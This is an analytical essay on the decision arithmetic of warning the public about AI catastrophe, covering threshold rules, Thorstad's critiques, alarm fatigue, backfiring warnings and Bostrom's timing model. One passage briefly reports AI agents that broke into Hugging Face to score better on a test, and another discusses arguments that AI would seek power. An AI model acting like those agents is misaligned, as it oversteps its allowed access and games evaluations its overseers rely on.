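Someone deciding whether to give a warning can use a simpler rule. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *L* the net loss that a timely warning would avert. A warning has a *p* chance of saving *L* and a 1 − *p* chance of wasting *C*, so it is worth giving when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranged, the rule is:

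warn if *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by the weather-forecast researchers Roulston and Smith, applies a version of this rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. In its example, six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $60 in all, whenever they run up the hill, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $600 in all. Since the villagers lose the $60 whether or not there is a wolf, a timely warning of a real wolf saves them a net $540. The threshold probability of a wolf is therefore 60/(60 + 540), or 10 per cent. The boy should shout even if he is 90 per cent sure there is no wolf, and the villagers should put up with many false alarms.

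When *L* is very large, the threshold is very small. A catastrophe that killed everyone in the country of 300 million would cost $3,000 trillion at $10 million a life. If a false alarm costs $30 billion and a warning would certainly prevent the catastrophe, the threshold is one in 100,000, which is lower than the probability that almost anyone seriously worried about the catastrophe would give it.

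But no open letter is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so *L* counts only the loss that the warning is expected to avert. If the warning had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the disaster, *L* would be $3 trillion and the threshold would be about 1 per cent, a thousand times higher than if it were certain to work. Campaigners who justify an alarm by the size of the disaster alone don't account for the chance that the alarm will fail to prevent it.

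### Tiny probabilities

Even with the right *L*, some people distrust any rule that lets a huge loss make up for a tiny probability. AI as Normal Technology compares such rules to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite. The objection applies especially to longtermists, who think improving the distant future is a moral priority, because they count people who might live millions of years from now.

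The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much of longtermists' moral outlook but disputes their arithmetic. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), he examines Nick Bostrom's 2013 calculation that, if the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million saves 100 million lives on average. Thorstad points out that those lives depend on humanity surviving for ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of that, people would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk in this century alone at 15 to 20 per cent, so the improvement Bostrom describes as tiny would require an enormous reduction in risk.

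Thorstad's second correction accounts for other dangers. People saved from a pandemic may still die in a nuclear war, so preventing the pandemic saves less of the future than it seems to. He applied this correction to an estimate that a $250 billion programme against biological disasters would cost between $18 and $50 for each year of life saved. With a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. Charities that fight malaria can save a year of life for about $100.

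These corrections matter much less if the calculation counts only people now alive. Jones's formula gives future generations no weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending more on prevention. They think democratic governments can't adopt the longtermist argument because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people today.

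Thorstad has a different objection, which is specific to AI. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he argues that so much political concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the main one is weak. That argument is that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, since power is useful for most goals. Thorstad replies that money is useful for most of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. Similarly, he argues, an AI would have to be extraordinarily indifferent to people to take over the world.

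The agents that broke into Hugging Face to do better on a test committed something like a robbery, so a model's grasp of right and wrong is less reassuring than Thorstad suggests. They were still far from seeking control of the world, but the threshold rule requires only a probability of danger above the threshold, not a strong argument for the danger. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether alarming the public requires more than that, because they can disagree about the burden of proof.

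### Alarms that lose their force

The basic rule assumes that people respond equally well to every warning. Roulston and Smith also worked out the best threshold when false alarms make people less likely to respond. If acting costs 1 per cent of the possible loss, the basic rule is to warn when the probability of the loss reaches 1 per cent. If listeners are moderately impatient with false alarms, the best threshold can rise to about 30 per cent, and using it can cut the average cost by more than half. A forecaster who waits for stronger evidence gives up some chances to help, but people are more likely to respond to the warnings that are issued.

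The benefit of waiting is much smaller when strong evidence is rare. If listeners act only on near-certain warnings, and such warnings hardly ever come, raising the threshold saves less than 5 per cent. AI risk advocates may be closer to this case, because they are unlikely to be nearly certain of a catastrophe before it happens.

Researchers don't agree on whether false alarms have this effect even for tornadoes, which are far easier to study. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that people in the south-eastern United States were no less likely to take shelter in counties with more false alarms. Residents also had little idea how many of their local warnings had been false. But *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found more casualties where false alarms were more common. Politicians probably remember who gave them a false warning better than residents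 remember false tornado warnings, so the problem may be worse for advocates than for weather forecasters.

Warnings can also fail because listeners suspect deception. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a theoretical paper from 2026, models two laboratories that each have private evidence of danger. Either one might exaggerate to make its rival slow down, so even good evidence may not persuade them to act together.

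### Alarms that change the danger

Doctors use the same threshold to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that the threshold works only if the probability of the disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. When they are not, a doctor can count the same harm twice. The paper's alternative compares the harm of treatment with the proportion of the risk that treatment removes.

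A warning about AI is worth giving if *p* × *f* × *D* is greater than the cost of warning, where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *f* is the fraction of the risk that the warning removes, and *D* is the damage a catastrophe would do. If the warning inspires someone to start another AI company, *f* may be negative. Then no probability is high enough to justify the warning, and a larger *D* makes the warning more harmful. This is the most serious objection for people who fear a catastrophe, because they can't answer it by pointing to how much damage one would do.

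### Three ways to read the same evidence

Readers could agree about everything the warnings caused and still reach different totals, because they value the results differently.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the distraction argument and adds that long-range forecasts made with little confidence should be dismissed. A reader who puts present harms first and gives the fall in catastrophe risk no value gets a total of −$17 billion in the invented example. Distraction from those harms would lower the total further, though the evidence for it is thin. But that reader might value the law's incident reports for exposing discrimination or fraud, and so support the law while regretting the movement behind it.

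Someone who puts preventing catastrophe first, out of concern for future generations, might value each one-in-a-million reduction in risk at $30 billion instead of $3 billion. The total would then be +$283 billion, and compliance costs would hardly affect it. This reader has most reason to worry about acceleration, which may be why some of the harshest critics of OpenAI and Anthropic are AI safety researchers.

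Someone who puts growth first, and expects advanced AI to cure diseases and make people richer, may count its early arrival as a gain. If each year gained is worth $34 billion instead of costing that much, the total is +$47 billion. That figure is positive partly because the advocates sped up AI's arrival, which many of them regret.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how high the risk of death from superintelligence could be before building it lowered the life expectancy of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom, whose book did much to start the warnings, supposes that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Building it would then raise life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years of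 life, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

In Bostrom's fuller model in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the best choice is often a delay of up to a few years while researchers make AI safer, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (Haggstrom), calls the paper's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he was working out what one moral view implies and did not endorse it all things considered.

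### The whole movement and the next warning

An overall judgment of the AI risk movement includes whatever its advocates did to speed up AI development by helping to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Staying silent now would not undo that, so it should not affect whether someone supports the next open letter. A person who thinks the movement has done more harm than good can still support the letter.

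The opposite is also possible. Suppose the first of ten similar letters is worth $10 billion and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. Together they are worth almost $20 billion, an average of about $2 billion each, but an eleventh would add only about $10 million. If the signatories would lose $50 million worth of credibility by sending it, they should not send it.

Returns don't always diminish steadily. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Hugging Face break-in raised the value of advocacy compared with many kinds of technical research. The break-in gave companies stronger commercial reasons to make their models safe, so a donor who funds this kind of research may only be saving them money. But politicians may need someone to explain what happened and to have a plan ready before a larger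 accident.

The post even suggests that research which prevents small, visible accidents may do slight harm, because those accidents persuade governments to act. Relying on such accidents is dangerous, since nobody can be sure that the next one will be small. The post also doesn't estimate how much an extra dollar of advocacy would achieve, and it acknowledges that technology companies would probably respond to more advocacy by spending more on lobbying, as they did before the 2026 elections. It is easier to defend the post's narrower advice that, before funding a piece of safety research, a donor should ask whether an AI company would do the same work within a few months.
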